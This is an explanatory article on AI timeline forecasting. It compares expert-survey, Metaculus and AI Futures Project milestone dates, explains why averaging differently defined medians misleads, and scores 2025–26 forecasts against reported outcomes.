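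Even members of the same group can disagree about the time between two milestones. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the group's model did in January 2026, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half earlier, which makes the gap between them about three years shorter.

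### Comparing the dates

| Definition | Whose forecast | Asked or published | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most professions as well as a typical person | Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 2012–13 | 2040–2050 |
| AI can do every task better and more cheaply | Grace and colleagues' respondents | 2016 | 2061 |
| Every occupation can be automated | The same survey | 2016 | 2138 |
| AI can do 90% of paid tasks | Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents | 2018 | 2043 |
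| AI can do 99% of paid tasks | The same people | 2018 | 2068 |
| AI can do every or almost every task | Horowitz's respondents | 2019 | 2060 |
| AI can do every task better and more cheaply | Grace and colleagues' respondents | 2023 | 2047 |
| Every occupation can be automated | The same survey | 2023 | 2116 |
| Transformative AI | Metaculus | February 2026 | 2040 |
| World output 30% above its earlier peak | Metaculus | February 2026 | 2059 |
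| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | LEAP's experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo, Halstead, Lifland | August 2026 | November 2027, January 2029, January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The oldest row comes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Its date is 11 to 21 years earlier than that of Grace's 2016 survey, which used a deliberately stricter definition. The definition may well explain the difference, but the surveys had different respondents and were three or four years apart, so nobody can be sure.

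Forecasters can disagree by decades even when they use the same definition. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. That 44-year gap is more than half as large as the gap between the two wordings. Among the AI Futures Project's forecasters, the date depends more on the person than on the milestone. In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for the Automated Coder were 26 months apart, while Kokotajlo's own dates for the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher were only about a year apart.

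People can use the same term and have different thresholds in mind. The AI Futures Project attributes part of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland to what an Automated Coder has to do. Kokotajlo thinks it can be less reliable and complete shorter tasks than Lifland would require. Another part seems to come from different intuitions about where the recent progress of coding agents is heading. Mowshowitz uses the group's definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher and had read the same METR report, but puts the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

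It makes no sense to average the medians in the table, because the result (about 2081 for 2047 and 2116) would not be a forecast of any milestone. Some of the dates are also conditional. LEAP's 2050 leaves out the chance that a majority never agrees, and the AI Futures Project's dates assume that companies do not deliberately slow down. Published dates may not be medians. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later.

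Averaging the three August medians for the Automated Coder gives December 2028. The medians all refer to the same event, but their average hides how uncertain the forecasters were. Lifland gave a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. A better method is to choose one event and one set of conditions, then average the probabilities that different people give for each year.

### Capability, adoption and effect

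Mowshowitz lists six things people may be timing when they talk about AI timelines, including new capabilities, effects on the physical world, and the point after which humans can no longer change course. For economic forecasts, it helps to separate what AI can do, how widely people use it, and what appears in the statistics.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all office work by 2035. If it can, she gives a 40% chance that firms will be using it for most of that work by then. If they are, she gives a 50% chance that world output will have grown by more than 10% in some year. Her chances for the three stages are therefore 70%, 28% and 14%. If new evidence raises the first to 95% and her two conditional estimates stay the same, the others rise to 38% and 19%.

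| By 2035 | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all office work | 70% | 95% |
| Firms also use it for most of that work | 28% | 38% |
| World output has also grown by over 10% in a year | 14% | 19% |

The same person could therefore truthfully answer 70%, 28% or 14% to a question about "transformative AI by 2035", depending on which definition the questioner meant. The new evidence adds 25 percentage points to her forecast for capability but only five to her forecast for growth. It might add a little more to the growth forecast, because firms would have longer to adopt AI if it became capable earlier.

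Now suppose another forecaster gives probabilities of 30%, 80% and 60% for the three steps. His probability for growth is also about 14%. If someone asked only about growth, the two would seem to agree, although she expects capable AI with slow adoption and he doubts that AI will be capable in time. Asking about all three steps would reveal the disagreement, and the outcome of the first step might settle much of it years before the growth figures could.

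### Which forecasts people could check

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from roughly the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. Several of the forecasts were his own, since he writes about AI and is a member of LEAP. The forecasts fit the three stages quite well.

| Stage | Forecast | What happened |
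|---|---|---|
| Capability | Todd: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Capability | Todd: AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Capability | Most forecasters: a three-hour time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Adoption | Most forecasters: AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
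| Adoption | Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect | Todd and most forecasters: no large effect on output or employment yet | No large effect |

Forecasters badly underestimated capability, underestimated adoption somewhat less, and were about right on economic effects. This is what one would expect if better AI takes years to change the economy. But it is weak evidence about how long the delay will be, because "no large effect within 18 months" was a safe prediction on almost any view.

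The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers took part in another round of the survey that Grace had started. Their median date for AI solving an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Because the question named a specific kind of achievement, he couldn't later claim to have meant something else.

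A scenario with many numbers can be harder to score. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that events were moving at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027* when they grouped the predictions by category. When they counted each prediction separately, the average was 75% and the median 84%. The result also depends on the measure. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that by their estimate the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while the leading companies' revenue was at 80%. Revenue later overtook the scenario, and by September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion predicted for the largest AI company.

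Good benchmark results may not change a sceptic's date for AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that some people have long timelines because they think benchmarks are weak evidence of progress towards human-level AI, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. A perfect score on FrontierMath would not surprise them. Testing their view would require asking them about something they do consider informative, such as whether AI can finish a month-long project without help.

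Todd's main claim is harder to check than any of his figures. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Even if everyone agrees in 2030 that AGI has not arrived, he can fairly say that he claimed only a significant chance.
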